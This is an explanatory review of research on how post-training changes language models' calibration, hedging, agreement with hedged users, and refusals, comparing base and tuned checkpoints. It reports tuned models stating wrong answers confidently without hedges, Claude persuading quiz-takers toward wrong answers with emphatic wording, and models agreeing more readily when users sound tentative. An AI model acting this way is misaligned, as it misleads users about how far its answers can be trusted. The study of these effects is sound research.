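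The researchers offer an explanation based on pretraining. Suppose a model gives its top answers a probability of 70 per cent, but they are right only 60 per cent of the time. The model could predict text better by lowering that probability, and pretraining rewards any change that improves prediction. So a base model should lose this kind of overconfidence if it can estimate how likely each answer is before it starts writing. When they had base models reason step by step first, calibration got worse, as this explanation implies.

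Calibration also broke down in models trained with reinforcement learning, possibly because rewarding right answers pushes a model to always give its most likely answer. Suppose a model gives three possible answers with probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 per cent, and each is right that often. If it samples among them, it will be right 38 per cent of the time (0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38). If it always gives the first answer, it will be right 50 per cent of the time, but its apparent confidence will rise to 100 per cent.

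Training can worsen calibration even without human raters. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), a program checks whether each answer is right. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) notes that such rewards are known to worsen calibration and proposes a second reward to counteract this. The second reward is given to right answers that agree with the model's other samples and to wrong answers that disagree with them.

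In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how confidence changes at each stage of training. They asked 22,267 trivia questions and counted an answer as confident if its tokens had an average probability of at least 95 per cent. The most useful comparison is Tülu 3, a version of Llama 3.1 whose developers published a checkpoint from each stage. The last column is calculated from the other two.

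| Stage | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | Share of confident answers that were wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base | 6.49% | 0.28% | 4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 13.25% | 1.16% | 8% |
| DPO | 21.29% | 2.79% | 12% |
| RLVR | 24.62% | 3.83% | 13% |

Confident errors became almost 14 times as common and confident right answers almost four times as common, so the share of confident answers that were wrong tripled. This makes the model's confidence much less useful for deciding which answers to check.

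The largest relative increase in confident errors came during supervised fine-tuning, before any training on preference data. This partly agrees with *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023), which found that training on example instructions damaged calibration and that RLHF afterwards did little further harm. In Tülu 3, however, DPO more than doubled the confident errors again. Training on human preferences is at most one of several causes of these errors.

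Huang and colleagues also tested three of the tuned models without the markers that normally separate the user's turns from the model's. For one Llama model, confident errors fell from 637 to 108, compared with 18 for its base version. They attribute most of the increase over base models to changes in the models' weights, but in two of the three models, most of the extra errors disappeared without the chat format. Post-training is still responsible, because the format only has this effect after post-training, but the errors are partly behavior learned for chats. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) found a related problem in Llama 2, whose chat version was more sensitive than the base model to how a question was phrased.

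None of this shows a loss of hedges, because Huang and colleagues told the models to reply with only a name, which left no room for "probably". Correcting a model's probabilities also may not change how often it hedges. Raising a model's *temperature* setting spreads its probability more evenly over possible tokens. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), an RLHF model looked badly calibrated, but raising the temperature to 2.5 largely corrected its probabilities on several tests. The models Zhou and colleagues tested still used more boosters than hedges at the highest temperatures available.

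### Whether the remaining hedges track error

The hedges that tuned models do produce are somewhat informative. In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, 32 per cent of hedged answers were right, compared with 53 per cent of boosted ones. Random guessing would have scored 25 per cent. A hedge was therefore a reasonable warning of error, but nearly half of the boosted answers were also wrong.

Those models date from 2023 and mostly hedged because a prompt asked them to. *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) tested five newer open-weight models, including Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b, with prompts that didn't mention uncertainty. The models answered 142 factual questions, both in a clear form and with a crucial detail removed. For example, "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?" Two of the researchers then marked the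 answers for correctness and hedging.

The models hedged 24.7 per cent of their wrong answers and 11.1 per cent of their right ones. Of the hedged answers, 64 per cent were wrong, compared with 40 per cent of the unhedged answers. Given one wrong answer and one right answer drawn at random, a reader could guess that the more doubtful-sounding one is wrong, tossing a coin if they sound alike. The reader would be correct 56 per cent of the time, barely better than chance.

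The models often guessed without signalling it. When a question lacked a crucial detail, they asked for it or declined to answer about a third of the time. They answered the rest, and 52 per cent of those answers were wrong. They hedged wrong answers to the incomplete questions only slightly more often than wrong answers to the clear ones (27 against 22 per cent), a difference that could be due to chance. Only 6 per cent of the answers to incomplete questions mentioned the missing detail or stated an assumption about it.

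The figure of 75.3 per cent depends partly on what counts as a hedge. Sadi and colleagues sorted answers into hedged, qualified and assertive, and "qualified" included both plain statements and words such as "likely" and "generally", which most lists count as hedges. With a broader list, fewer wrong answers would have been free of hedges. They also told the models to answer "accurately and concisely", which may have discouraged qualifications. The study didn't include base models, so it can't show whether post-training removed hedges or whether the models lacked them from the start.

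Hedges would be more useful if each phrase had a consistent meaning. Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*, asked seven models to express their confidence in words and recorded how often answers with each phrase were right. The rates from one set of questions predicted accuracy on similar questions to within about 8 percentage points on average, but on a different set the average error was about 18 points. If "fairly certain" means 90 per cent on common-sense questions and 65 per cent on legal ones, a user who asks both kinds can't rely on the phrase. The more accurate models used phrases more consistently, which suggests that the problem may shrink as models improve, though seven models are few for judging a trend.

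A hedging phrase could also reflect a model's own confidence, even when that confidence is misplaced. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this with 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They estimated a model's confidence in each sentence from how rarely its other answers to the same question contradicted that sentence. For most models, the order of phrases by confidence was similar from one set of questions to the next. But much of this agreement depended on counting the absence of a hedge as one of the phrases. When Liu and Cohan left it out, the correlation between rankings for Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 0.86 to 0.39. Whether a model hedges at all is therefore a much better guide to its confidence than which hedge it chooses.

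One possible reason is that models learn expressions of confidence separately from the facts they apply to. Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, asked models whose training data is public for the probability that an answer was right. For each reply, they found ten training texts that resembled the question and answer, and ten that resembled the request for a probability. They estimated which texts had influenced the stated probability more by checking whether training on each text would change the model in the same direction as training on the reply.

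In OLMo 2 with 13 billion parameters, texts about confidence usually had more influence than texts about the subject, while in the 7-billion-parameter version, texts about the subject usually had more. Both patterns held for pretraining and post-training data. Post-training methods also increased the relative influence of texts about confidence in some models and decreased it in others, so there is no general answer to whether stated confidence comes from pretraining or is added in post-training. The method only estimates influence, and it was applied to confidence stated as numbers, not to hedges.

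### When fewer hedges are an improvement

A model that knows more should hedge less. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, and hedges on 20 of those and on 30 of the 40 it gets wrong. A better model gets 80 right, and hedges on 5 of those and on 15 of the 20 it gets wrong. The better model hedges on 20 answers instead of 50, but both models hedge on three quarters of their errors. The better model's hedges are also a better warning, since 75 per cent of its hedged answers are wrong, compared with 60 per cent for the first model. Researchers therefore can't infer overconfidence from a fall in the hedge rate without also considering accuracy.

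This argument is stronger when comparing old models with new ones than when comparing a base model with its tuned version, because a model learns most of its facts in pretraining. Huang and colleagues' results conflict on whether post-training made their models more accurate. In one set of figures, Mistral 7B's accuracy falls from 52 to 42 per cent after tuning. In another, which splits the same questions into two collections, its accuracy rises on both.

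Greater knowledge can't explain why the models that Sadi and colleagues tested didn't hedge more. Even on the clear questions, 39 per cent of their answers were wrong, and they hedged fewer than a quarter of the wrong ones. Some of the questions were faulty because they referred to answer options that the researchers had left out, but the missing options gave the models even more reason to express doubt.

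It is less clear that post-training removed useful hedges. Zhou and colleagues found that base models were more likely to produce hedges than boosters, but they didn't report whether the hedged answers were more often wrong. The small base models that Chen and colleagues tested expressed doubt at about the same rate on familiar and unfamiliar questions. If larger base models also hedge mainly because people on forums do, users lose little when those hedges disappear. But GPT-3 learned from worked examples to hedge its less likely answers, which suggests that a base model has some of the information it needs to hedge usefully, even if it doesn't normally express it.

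A wrong answer without a hedge can mislead users, because they treat plain statements as confident. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, people relied on plain openings almost as often as on boosted ones. In a second experiment, people played 50 rounds with an imaginary assistant and learned after each round whether it had been right. One group saw five wrong answers with boosters in the first 20 rounds, and another saw five right answers with hedges. In the remaining 30 rounds, the assistant hedged only when it was wrong. In those rounds, the group that had seen overconfident answers made the right choice 86 per cent of the time, and the other group did so 98 per cent of the time. Each group had only 25 people, but the difference suggests that unjustified confidence does more lasting harm than unnecessary doubt.

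Researchers could find out which hedges disappear during post-training by asking each Tülu 3 checkpoint the same factual questions and counting hedges separately in right and wrong answers. The prompts should allow full-sentence answers without mentioning certainty. They should also include the same few worked examples, some hedged and some plain, so that the base model answers the questions too. If hedges disappeared mainly from right answers, post-training would have made the remaining ones more informative. If they disappeared equally from both, it would have taught the model to sound sure whether or not its answers were right.

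## Ordinary prose from base and tuned models, stage by stage

In ordinary prose, whether post-training makes a model more or less cautious depends on which words researchers count. The tuned versions of Llama 3 use fewer phrases like "something like" than the base versions, but more verbs like "may" and "could".

Researchers can measure this by giving a model about the first 500 words of a human text and comparing its continuation with what the author wrote next. A model given the start of a newspaper article should continue in the same style and hedge about as often as journalists do.

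### What Biber's features count

Reinhart and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs write like humans?*, made this comparison with 8,290 English texts from research articles, news, fiction, podcasts, blogs and film or television scripts. They tested two sizes of Llama 3, each in a base and a tuned version, and two tuned models from OpenAI. Their preprint lists the rates of 66 features, most of them grammatical, which the linguist Douglas Biber compiled to describe how registers differ. (The journal version appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in February 2025.)

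Three of these features have some connection with caution. Biber's *hedges* are a short list of phrases such as "at about", "something like" and "almost". *Downtoners* are words such as "barely", "nearly" and "slightly". *Possibility modals* are "can", "may", "might" and "could".

None of the three quite matches the usual meaning of a hedge. "The road is slightly wet" contains a downtoner, but it is a firm claim about a small amount of water. "Almost 500 people came" gives a rough number without expressing much doubt about it. "May" and "might" come closest, but they share a category with "can", which often expresses ability, as in "she can swim".

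### Hedges fell and modal verbs rose

In this table, the model columns give each rate as a percentage of the human rate.

| Feature | People, per 1,000 words | Llama 3 70B, base | Llama 3 70B, tuned | GPT-4o (tuned) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hedges ("something like") | 1.3 | 92% | 67% | 63% |
| Downtoners ("slightly") | 1.9 | 73% | 57% | 118% |
| Possibility modals ("may") | 5.7 | 99% | 116% | 104% |
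| "Seem" and "appear" | 0.7 | 105% | 128% | 179% |
| Amplifiers ("extremely") | 2.1 | 85% | 45% | 46% |
| Emphatics ("really") | 9.2 | 75% | 98% | 68% |

The base model used possibility modals almost exactly as often as people did. It used 8 per cent fewer hedges, possibly because it partly matched the lower rate in the openings it was given rather than because it failed to imitate people. People used 1.1 hedges per 1,000 words in the openings and 1.3 in the continuations, while the base model used about 1.2.

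Downtoners differ in that the base model already underused them, producing only 73 per cent as many as humans, whose rate was 1.9 in both the openings and the continuations. Post-training widened the gap.

Post-training cut the 70B model's rate of hedges by more than a quarter, from 92 to 67 per cent of the human rate, and raised its rate of possibility modals from 99 to 116 per cent. Llama 3 8B changed in the same way, with hedges falling from 89 to 62 per cent and modals rising from 99 to 111. These differences are too large to be chance, since the human sample and each model's sample contain around four million words each, and even the rarer features appear thousands of times.

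Hedges, downtoners and possibility modals together occur about 8.9 times per 1,000 words for people, 8.2 for the 70B base model and 8.6 for its tuned version. By this combined count, post-training hardly changed how cautious the model sounded. Within that total, Biber's hedges fell sharply and modals rose. The modals probably deserve the most weight, because "may" and "might" weaken a claim, but the published rate doesn't show how much of the increase came from "can".

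The evidence on boosters is also mixed. On factual questions, models trained with RLHF used more boosters than hedges. In these continuations, post-training nearly halved Llama's use of amplifiers but raised its use of emphatics to the human rate. The tuned 70B model used "obviously" about 1/55 as often as people did, and GPT-4o Mini used "extremely" about 1/300 as often.

OpenAI's models also differ from Llama and from each other. GPT-4o Mini used half as many hedges as people did, but 44 per cent more possibility modals and 55 per cent more downtoners, for a total of about 11.8 per 1,000 words. OpenAI hasn't released the base versions of these models, so nobody outside the company can say how much of these differences came from post-training.

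A shift towards formal writing might explain why hedges fell while modals rose. Reinhart and colleagues conclude that post-training teaches a dense, noun-heavy style, and phrases like "something like" suit conversation better than such prose. A model that replaced "it was something like a fever" with "it may have been a fever" would lose a hedge, gain a modal, and sound about as tentative as before. The explanation fits GPT-4o, which used contractions such as "can't" only 60 per cent as often as people did. It fits Llama less well, because the tuned 70B model used more contractions than both people and its base version.

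### Prompts and missing texts

The base and tuned models differed in their prompts as well as their training. The base models received only the opening of each text, while the tuned models also received an instruction to continue in the same style and write exactly 500 words. Any effect of that instruction is mixed in with the effect of post-training.

Reinhart and colleagues started with 12,000 texts and ended with 8,290. They dropped a text for all six models if any one of them refused to continue it, produced nonsense, or wrote fewer than 100 words. This means all the models are compared on the same texts, but it also removes the passages that provoked refusals, which are probably the ones where a tuned model would have been most cautious.

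In *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?*, Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues (2026) raise the more basic objection that continuation mainly tests pretraining, because the opening already shows the model which register to use. They instead gave seven tuned models a topic and a situation, such as a forum for short stories, and had them write from scratch. They combined 67 of Biber's features into a single measure of distance from human writing. In all five registers they tried, every model was further from the human texts than two random samples of human texts were from each other. Including up to three human examples in the prompt usually made little difference.

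If they are right, the continuation method hides part of what post-training does to hedging. Giving a tuned model 500 words of a detective story largely prevents it from switching to a more heavily hedged register. So the small changes in Llama's prose don't show that users see little change when they ask it for medical advice, where no opening passage sets the register. Nieth and colleagues prefer to have models write texts from scratch, but this doesn't work for base models, which tend not to follow instructions. Researchers therefore need continuations to compare base and tuned models, and texts written from scratch to see which registers the tuned model uses without an opening passage.

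### The AI Brown corpus

Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *AI Brown and AI Koditex*, applied the continuation method to much larger models. For AI Brown, they took 500 British texts of many genres, used the first 500 words of each as a prompt, and kept the remaining 1,500 or so for comparison. The models include the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 405B. They also include davinci-002, an OpenAI base model whose training text ends in 2021, before chatbot text became common on the web.

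In a companion paper, *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025), they scored the continuations on six dimensions that Biber derived from features that tend to occur together. For each dimension they calculated

shift = (average difference between human and model continuations) ÷ (standard error of the difference between the two parts of the human texts)

Dividing this way accounts for how much people also change style partway through a text. By this measure, base Llama was closest to the human authors, with an overall distance comparable to the difference between people's own openings and continuations. The much older davinci-002 also did well, although it shifted significantly on three dimensions. Tuned Llama sometimes failed badly, producing a cluster of texts with nearly the same scores regardless of the style it was supposed to continue.

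This agrees with Reinhart and colleagues that base models imitate human style better, but it doesn't show who hedges more. In Biber's scheme, hedges, possibility modals and amplifiers all raise the score on the first dimension, which runs from informational to involved, conversational prose. Most models moved towards the informational end, but that could be because they used fewer hedges, fewer amplifiers or just fewer contractions.

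Milička and colleagues compared a version of GPT-3.5 that continues text directly with the chat version. The two differed mostly in fiction, while their news and academic prose was about the same. An average over all genres would have hidden the difference in fiction. At one point the paper calls the first version a base model, but OpenAI had tuned both.

Prompts also affected style and refusals. With the long set of instructions that ChatGPT used at the time, GPT-3.5 wrote in a style closer to that of newer GPT-4 models than to its own style with a short instruction. Refusals rose from none of the 500 texts to 35. The model's weights were the same in both cases, so post-training alone can't explain the difference. Base Llama with no instruction has eight recorded refusals at the same temperature setting, and tuned Llama with the short instruction has none.

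In a Czech version of the corpus, the hedge "I think that" is among the most common four-word sequences in the human reference corpus. It isn't in the models' top ten, which includes "it is important to realize". This difference is weak evidence that the models hedge less, because the human corpus probably includes speech, where people often say "I think". The published counts imply that it contains about 11 million words and punctuation marks, far more than the 676 written texts that served as prompts.

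The generated texts are free to download, so anyone could make a fairer comparison. At the ordinary temperature setting of 1, base Llama wrote about 451,000 words for AI Brown and tuned Llama 828,000, enough for thousands of hedges at the rates Hyland found in research articles. A count of disclaimers and refusals would need the raw files, because the cleaned ones leave out apologies and remarks such as "Certainly! Here is a continuation". The comparison would also need continuations cut to the same length, since tuned Llama's are almost twice as long as the base model's.

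### Claude and paid human persuaders

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), people taking a quiz chatted with a partner who tried to persuade them to choose a particular answer, which was wrong for about half the questions. The partner was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person paid for succeeding. People chose the answer Claude argued for 68 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for human persuaders.

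Claude hedged less than the human persuaders. The researchers counted hedges such as "maybe" and "probably" using one of Hyland's word lists. The density of hedges was 0.60 lower in Claude's messages, a difference six times its standard error. If the densities are percentages of words, that is 6 fewer hedges per 1,000 words. Claude's messages also had a 0.46 lower density of words such as "deeply", but a 0.15 higher density of words for the extreme end of a scale, such as "completely" and "totally".

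The hedging result is hard to interpret because Claude wrote about 70 words per question and people wrote about 14. If each had hedged exactly once per question, people would have used about 71 hedges per 1,000 words and Claude about 14. Counting how many messages contain any hedge would help separate the effect of length from caution.

Hedging also didn't predict whether people went along with the answer, while words like "completely" did. The researchers estimate that these words account for about 1.5 percentage points of Claude's advantage, though they say the words may be a proxy for something else about its style. DeepSeek V3 used them even more than Claude but was less persuasive.

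This experiment is weak evidence about post-training. Claude had instructions to persuade, which gave it a reason not to sound doubtful. Without a base version for comparison, the experiment can't show where Claude's confidence came from. It does show that a tuned model can argue at length without much hedging, even when told to defend an answer chosen because it is wrong.

### Tracing a habit to a stage of training

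Comparing a base model with its finished version can't show which part of post-training caused a change. For that, researchers need a checkpoint from each stage. They can then give every checkpoint the same prompts and split the total change into steps:

final rate − base rate
= (rate after supervised fine-tuning − base rate)
+ (rate after DPO − rate after supervised fine-tuning)
+ (final rate − rate after DPO)

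Suppose a model uses 10 hedges per 1,000 words before post-training, 7 after supervised fine-tuning, 6 after DPO and 6 at the end. Supervised fine-tuning then accounts for three of the four lost hedges. This doesn't show what DPO would have done by itself, because DPO started from a model that had already learned to hedge less.

Some phrases are so rare in human writing that comparing a base checkpoint with a tuned one is enough to show roughly where they came from. "A testament to the" appears 163 times per million words in AI Brown and never in the human texts. Milička and colleagues found it mainly in tuned models from several companies, and rarely or never in base models. They suggest that developers spread it by training their models on other models' text. Hedges are harder to trace because people use them too, so a training stage can only change how often they appear.

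Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, traced a related habit through every stage. He asked 106 models about 20 everyday decisions, such as what to name a cat, and allowed them to answer only yes or no. Some questions ended confidently ("Luna is the better choice, right?") and others tentatively ("Luna is the better choice, maybe?"). He asked about both options, so that a model's own preference for Luna over Willow would cancel out. His measure was

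confidence gap = (share of yes answers to "maybe?") − (share of yes answers to "right?")

The gap averaged 27 percentage points, and 103 of the 106 models agreed more often when the user hedged.

Parikh then put the same questions to checkpoints from four open models. For three of them, he had the base model and a checkpoint after each of supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning. For Nemotron, he had only the base and final versions.

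| Model | Confidence gap after post-training |
| --- | --- |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 13 points |
| OLMo 3 7B | 10 points |
| Tülu 3 8B | 22 points |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 28 points |

The four base models had gaps between −4 and 5 points, none distinguishable from zero. This is good evidence that post-training introduced the habit in these models, and that it didn't simply carry over from pretraining text in which people agree more readily with tentative speakers.

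What post-training introduced is less certain. "Luna is the better choice, maybe?" can mean "Might Luna be better?", and a sensible answer to that is yes for both cats. A tuned model may interpret the question better than a base model. Parikh tried to make this reading less likely by asking "I should go with Luna, maybe?", and the gap across all the models shrank only to 21 points, but he didn't use that wording with the checkpoints. Base models also follow instructions poorly, so the question's ending may have had little effect on their answers. Hedges can affect base models, though, since adding "I think it's" or "I'm certain it's" to a trivia question changed how often GPT-3 answered correctly.

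The gap also doesn't measure how much the models themselves hedge, because Parikh allowed only yes or no, which removed the words a model would use to express doubt. He can't separate disagreement from refusal either. When someone read 47 longer replies that began with "no", 24 were refusals or some version of "it depends".

### What open checkpoints can't show

Parikh's other main result shows the limits of this approach. Many recent models agree *less* often when a user adds "right?" than when the user asks a neutral question. Agreement fell by 32 points for Claude Fable 5 and 28 for GPT-6.1 Sol. None of the open checkpoints showed a detectable drop at any stage, and post-training tended to make "right?" increase their agreement more. In OLMo 3.1 32B, for example, adding "right?" raised agreement by 9 points in the base model and by 16 after DPO.

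The developers of the newer models therefore probably do something in post-training that these four recipes lack, and the open checkpoints don't show what it is. Llama 3.3 70B, which anyone can download, also agreed 28 points less often after "right?", so the difference isn't simply between commercial and open models. The more relevant distinction is whether developers publish the intermediate stages, and those who do may not train their models as the leading companies do.

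The same could be true of hedging. If DPO removed hedges from Tülu 3, that would show that DPO can remove them, and a reasonable first guess would be that it does the same in other models trained on similar preferences. It wouldn't show that Anthropic or OpenAI removed hedges in the same way, or at all. Comparing the final open models with commercial ones would at least show whether they hedge similarly.

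### Counting hedges at every stage

None of these studies counts hedges at each stage of one model's training, but researchers could do so with existing tools. OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 supply the checkpoints. Reinhart and colleagues published a collection of more than 1,000 openings in each of six kinds of text, along with the human continuations. It lacks forum answers, so a researcher should add some written before ChatGPT's release.

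Every checkpoint should first continue the same openings without an instruction or chat formatting. The tuned checkpoints should then repeat the task with an instruction and chat formatting. The difference between the two runs would show how much the instruction and format affect the prose, an effect Reinhart and colleagues couldn't separate from that of training.

For counting hedges, van Nuenen and Sachdeva's list is better than Biber's because it includes "may" and "could". Someone would still have to read a few hundred matches from each checkpoint, because post-training might change what the words mean. If "could" mostly expressed doubt in the base model and mostly introduced suggestions in the tuned one, a steady rate would hide a fall in hedging. Boosters need a separate count, and so do disclaimers and refusals, which should be measured as the share of texts that contain them instead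 of a rate per 1,000 words.

All continuations should be the same length, perhaps 400 words, and each text should count equally. Otherwise a register in which one model writes more would distort the average. In the data from Reinhart and colleagues, podcasts supplied 27 per cent of the 70B base model's words but only 20 per cent of the human ones. Base models also sometimes get stuck repeating a word. Llama 3 8B wrote "Deborah" 308 times in a single text, and a model that got stuck on "maybe" would look extremely cautious. The researcher should set such texts aside and report how many there were at each stage. If a model refuses to continue a text, the researcher should record the refusal rather than remove that text for every model.

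The rates should be reported for each register, next to the human rate for the same texts. If each checkpoint produced 1,000 texts of 400 words per register, at 10 hedges per 1,000 words, there would be about 4,000 hedges in each register, easily enough to detect a 10 per cent change.

To test whether tuned models also shift to more cautious registers, the researcher could add a task like the one Nieth and colleagues used, which gives the model a situation and a topic but no opening. If the tuned checkpoints hedge at the human rate when continuing a forum answer but well above it when writing one from scratch, post-training has mostly changed which register they write in.

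The training data could then help explain any change. The Allen Institute for AI, which developed OLMo and Tülu, publishes the example answers and preference pairs as well as the checkpoints. If hedging fell during supervised fine-tuning, the example answers should contain fewer hedges than the base model's answers to the same prompts. If it fell during DPO, hedges should be less common in the preferred answers than in the rejected ones, after allowing for length. If neither is true, the model probably came to hedge less as a side effect of learning something else.

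## Refusals in base models and chatbot text on the web

Some base models refuse requests for help with a crime, even though they have only been trained to continue documents and have had no safety training. Refusal is the kind of caution that people most often credit to safety training, the part of post-training that teaches a model to turn down harmful requests.

### How often base models refuse

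In 2024, researchers gave 100 harmful requests to three base models: Alibaba's Qwen 1.5, Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's LLaMA 1. They labelled each request as the user's and had the model continue the text after a label for the assistant. A program counted a reply as a refusal if it began with a phrase such as "I cannot", "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". The base models refused 48 per cent of the requests on average, and their chat versions refused 90 per cent.

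In Qwen and Gemma, the base and chat versions shared an internal representation of refusal, which suggests that post-training strengthened a behavior already present in the base models. LLaMA 1 fit this pattern less well. The researchers warned against relying on the exact rates, because small changes to a prompt can change a base model's output a lot.

Later studies of other models found less refusal. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) gave 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests to three versions of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model.

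| Version of Llama 3.1 | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base | 21% | 1% |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 99% | 1% |
| Meta's final chat version | 98% | 0% |

The middle version comes from the Allen Institute for AI, so the last two rows aren't consecutive stages of one model's training. The column for harmless requests helps show whether a model refused selectively. Du and colleagues also counted replies that began with "I don't" as refusals, so a base model that answered everything with "I don't know" would have looked like a frequent refuser. The base version of Llama 3.1 usually complied, but it was selective, because it refused harmful requests about 20 times as often as harmless ones.

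The OLMo models give even less support to the idea that refusal comes from pretraining. According to *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026), an OLMo base model almost never refused, while every later checkpoint refused nearly all the harmful requests.

Researchers also disagree about how much of a base model's internal representation of refusal carries over to its tuned version. Du and colleagues found that base and tuned models represent refusal differently, including Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2, whose base and tuned versions had seemed to share a representation in 2024. The two results may be compatible, because the 2024 researchers tested whether the chat model's representation also mattered in the base model, and Du and colleagues tested the reverse. A tuned model could rely on a new representation that its base version also responds to.

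Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, found only a weak precursor of refusal in the base version of OLMo 3, but the model's ability to recognise moral content formed during pretraining and survived post-training. A base model may therefore have most of what it needs to tell which requests are harmful without being inclined to refuse them.

In *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, An, Kim and Kim (2024) fine-tuned four base models on answers without the requests. For example, a model might be trained on an itinerary for three days in Paris but not the question that prompted it. When the researchers mixed 100 to 500 refusals into 1,000 of these answers, the models learned to refuse harmful requests. With enough refusals, they did so nearly as often as models trained on each refusal together with its request, and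 the two groups wrongly refused harmless requests at similar rates.

Nobody had shown these models which requests to refuse, so they had probably learned much of that in pretraining. An and colleagues suggest that question-and-answer threads, such as those on Stack Exchange, teach base models how requests and replies go together. But the refusals in their training data also gave a large clue about the missing requests, because each one explained the rule behind it. A model trained on "I can't help with fraud" can infer that the request involved fraud.

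### Refusals from before ChatGPT

Base models could have learned to refuse from chatbots. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, people posted its replies, including refusals, across the web, and developers of later models collected them in their training data. Some developers also add chatbot text on purpose. Alibaba's report on Qwen 2 describes using earlier Qwen models to write pretraining text and mixing in examples of instructions and answers. Alibaba hasn't made clear whether it did the same for Qwen 1.5. If it did, Qwen 1.5 was never a base model in the strict sense.

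Neither explanation works for LLaMA 1, because Meta collected its web text before ChatGPT came out. The model still refused about half the harmful requests, either bluntly in a few words or by responding that it didn't understand the request or couldn't carry it out. Vicuna, a chat version that other researchers made by fine-tuning LLaMA 1 on conversations with ChatGPT, gave long moral explanations instead. The moralising probably came from those conversations.

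So a model can learn to refuse without reading any chatbot text. One of the 2024 researchers guessed that models learn this from ordinary human phrases like "Sorry, I can't help with that. I don't know how to." This is plausible, but forums probably contain few refusals, so most would have to come from text in which someone has to reply, such as emails, interviews and dialogue in novels.

Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, counted some related phrases in the Pile, a pretraining corpus completed before chatbot transcripts were common, and in Dolma, a newer corpus that includes some. She also counted these phrases in the example conversations that the Allen Institute used for supervised fine-tuning of OLMo 2.

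| Uses per billion tokens | The Pile | Dolma | Example conversations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "as an AI language model" | 0 | 0.28 | 2,664 |
| "I don't have feelings" | 2.4 | 2.9 | 175 |
| "I don't have access" | 72 | 100 | 729 |
| "I don't have time" | 226 | 366 | 106 |

People wrote that they lacked access or time long before chatbots did. The rate of "I don't have access" in the Pile implies about 28,000 uses, though many of these are probably complaints about things like locked files rather than replies to requests. Šekrst didn't count phrases like "I can't help with that" because she was studying what models write about their own minds. Anyone could count them with the same searchable index of the Pile, and reading a sample of the matches would show who was refusing requests and who had made them.

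Even if base models turn out to learn many of their refusals from human writing, that wouldn't link refusals to hostile readers. Someone who writes "Sorry, I can't help with that" to a stranger often just doesn't know the answer and apologises to be polite.

### Who seems to be speaking

The role a prompt sets up heavily affects how often a base model refuses. In a later check, the 12-billion-parameter version of Pythia, a family of base models trained on the Pile, refused 13 per cent of harmful requests when the prompt contained only the labels "User" and "Assistant". It refused all of the harmful requests when the prompt first described a chat in which an AI assistant gives polite and detailed answers.

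The model's weights were the same both times. The description changed what kind of document Pythia was continuing, and so what kind of person would plausibly speak next. In ordinary text, a courteous professional usually refuses to help with a crime. A gangster's henchman might agree, so a prompt that cast the speaker as one would probably get fewer refusals.

Refusal is in this respect part of a register. Pythia's training data presumably included many exchanges with receptionists, librarians and support staff, and the description made it write like them. It probably wasn't imitating chatbots, since the phrase "as an AI language model" never appears in the Pile's 383 billion tokens. When Šekrst collected 42,500 continuations from a much smaller Pythia, only 62 were written in the first person as an AI, and she judged all of them accidental.

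The check on Pythia has weaknesses. Pythia often produced nonsense, and many of its refusals were statements that it couldn't help. The check also didn't cover harmless requests, so Pythia may have been refusing everything.

In tuned models, too, the habit of speaking as an AI is attached to the assistant's role, which is signalled by formatting. Šekrst asked OLMo 2 about its inner life in several ways, and the finished chat model spoke as an AI in 34 per cent of its replies. When she removed the formatting that marks the assistant's turn, this fell to 5 per cent.

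This makes it hard to say how much post-training adds to refusal. Suppose a tuned Pythia refused every harmful request. Post-training would have added 87 percentage points compared with the base model under plain labels, but nothing compared with the base model under the description of a polite assistant. Post-training probably makes permanent what the description did for a single prompt, then makes the refusals more coherent and reliable. How much it changes them depends on the example conversations, the raters and each laboratory's written rules.

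### Filtering and rewriting the training text

Removing unsafe text from the corpus, which Google did for Gemma 2, could also cause refusals. If few examples of people complying with harmful requests remain, a refusal might become the most likely continuation.

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of such filtering. They pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different mixtures of text, gave them all safety training, and then trained them further on mathematics problems, which tends to weaken earlier safety training. The table shows how often each model then gave a harmful answer.

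| Pretraining text | Harmful answers |
| --- | --- |
| Unfiltered | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
| The same, plus rewritten versions of unsafe text | 33.6% |
| The same, plus dialogues with refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral lessons | 20.0% |

Filtering alone didn't make the models safer. The rise of five points may be due to chance, but there is no sign of the large drop that the filtering explanation predicts. Adding refusals to the pretraining text reduced harmful answers by 8.5 points, which favours chatbot transcripts and synthetic instruction data as explanations for what Qwen and Gemma do. The evidence is indirect, because Maini and colleagues counted harmful answers instead of refusals, and did so after post-training. They also tested base models on unfinished harmful texts. The ordinary model produced harmful continuations 44 per cent of the time, compared with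 11 per cent for one trained with their full method, but a harmless continuation isn't necessarily a refusal.

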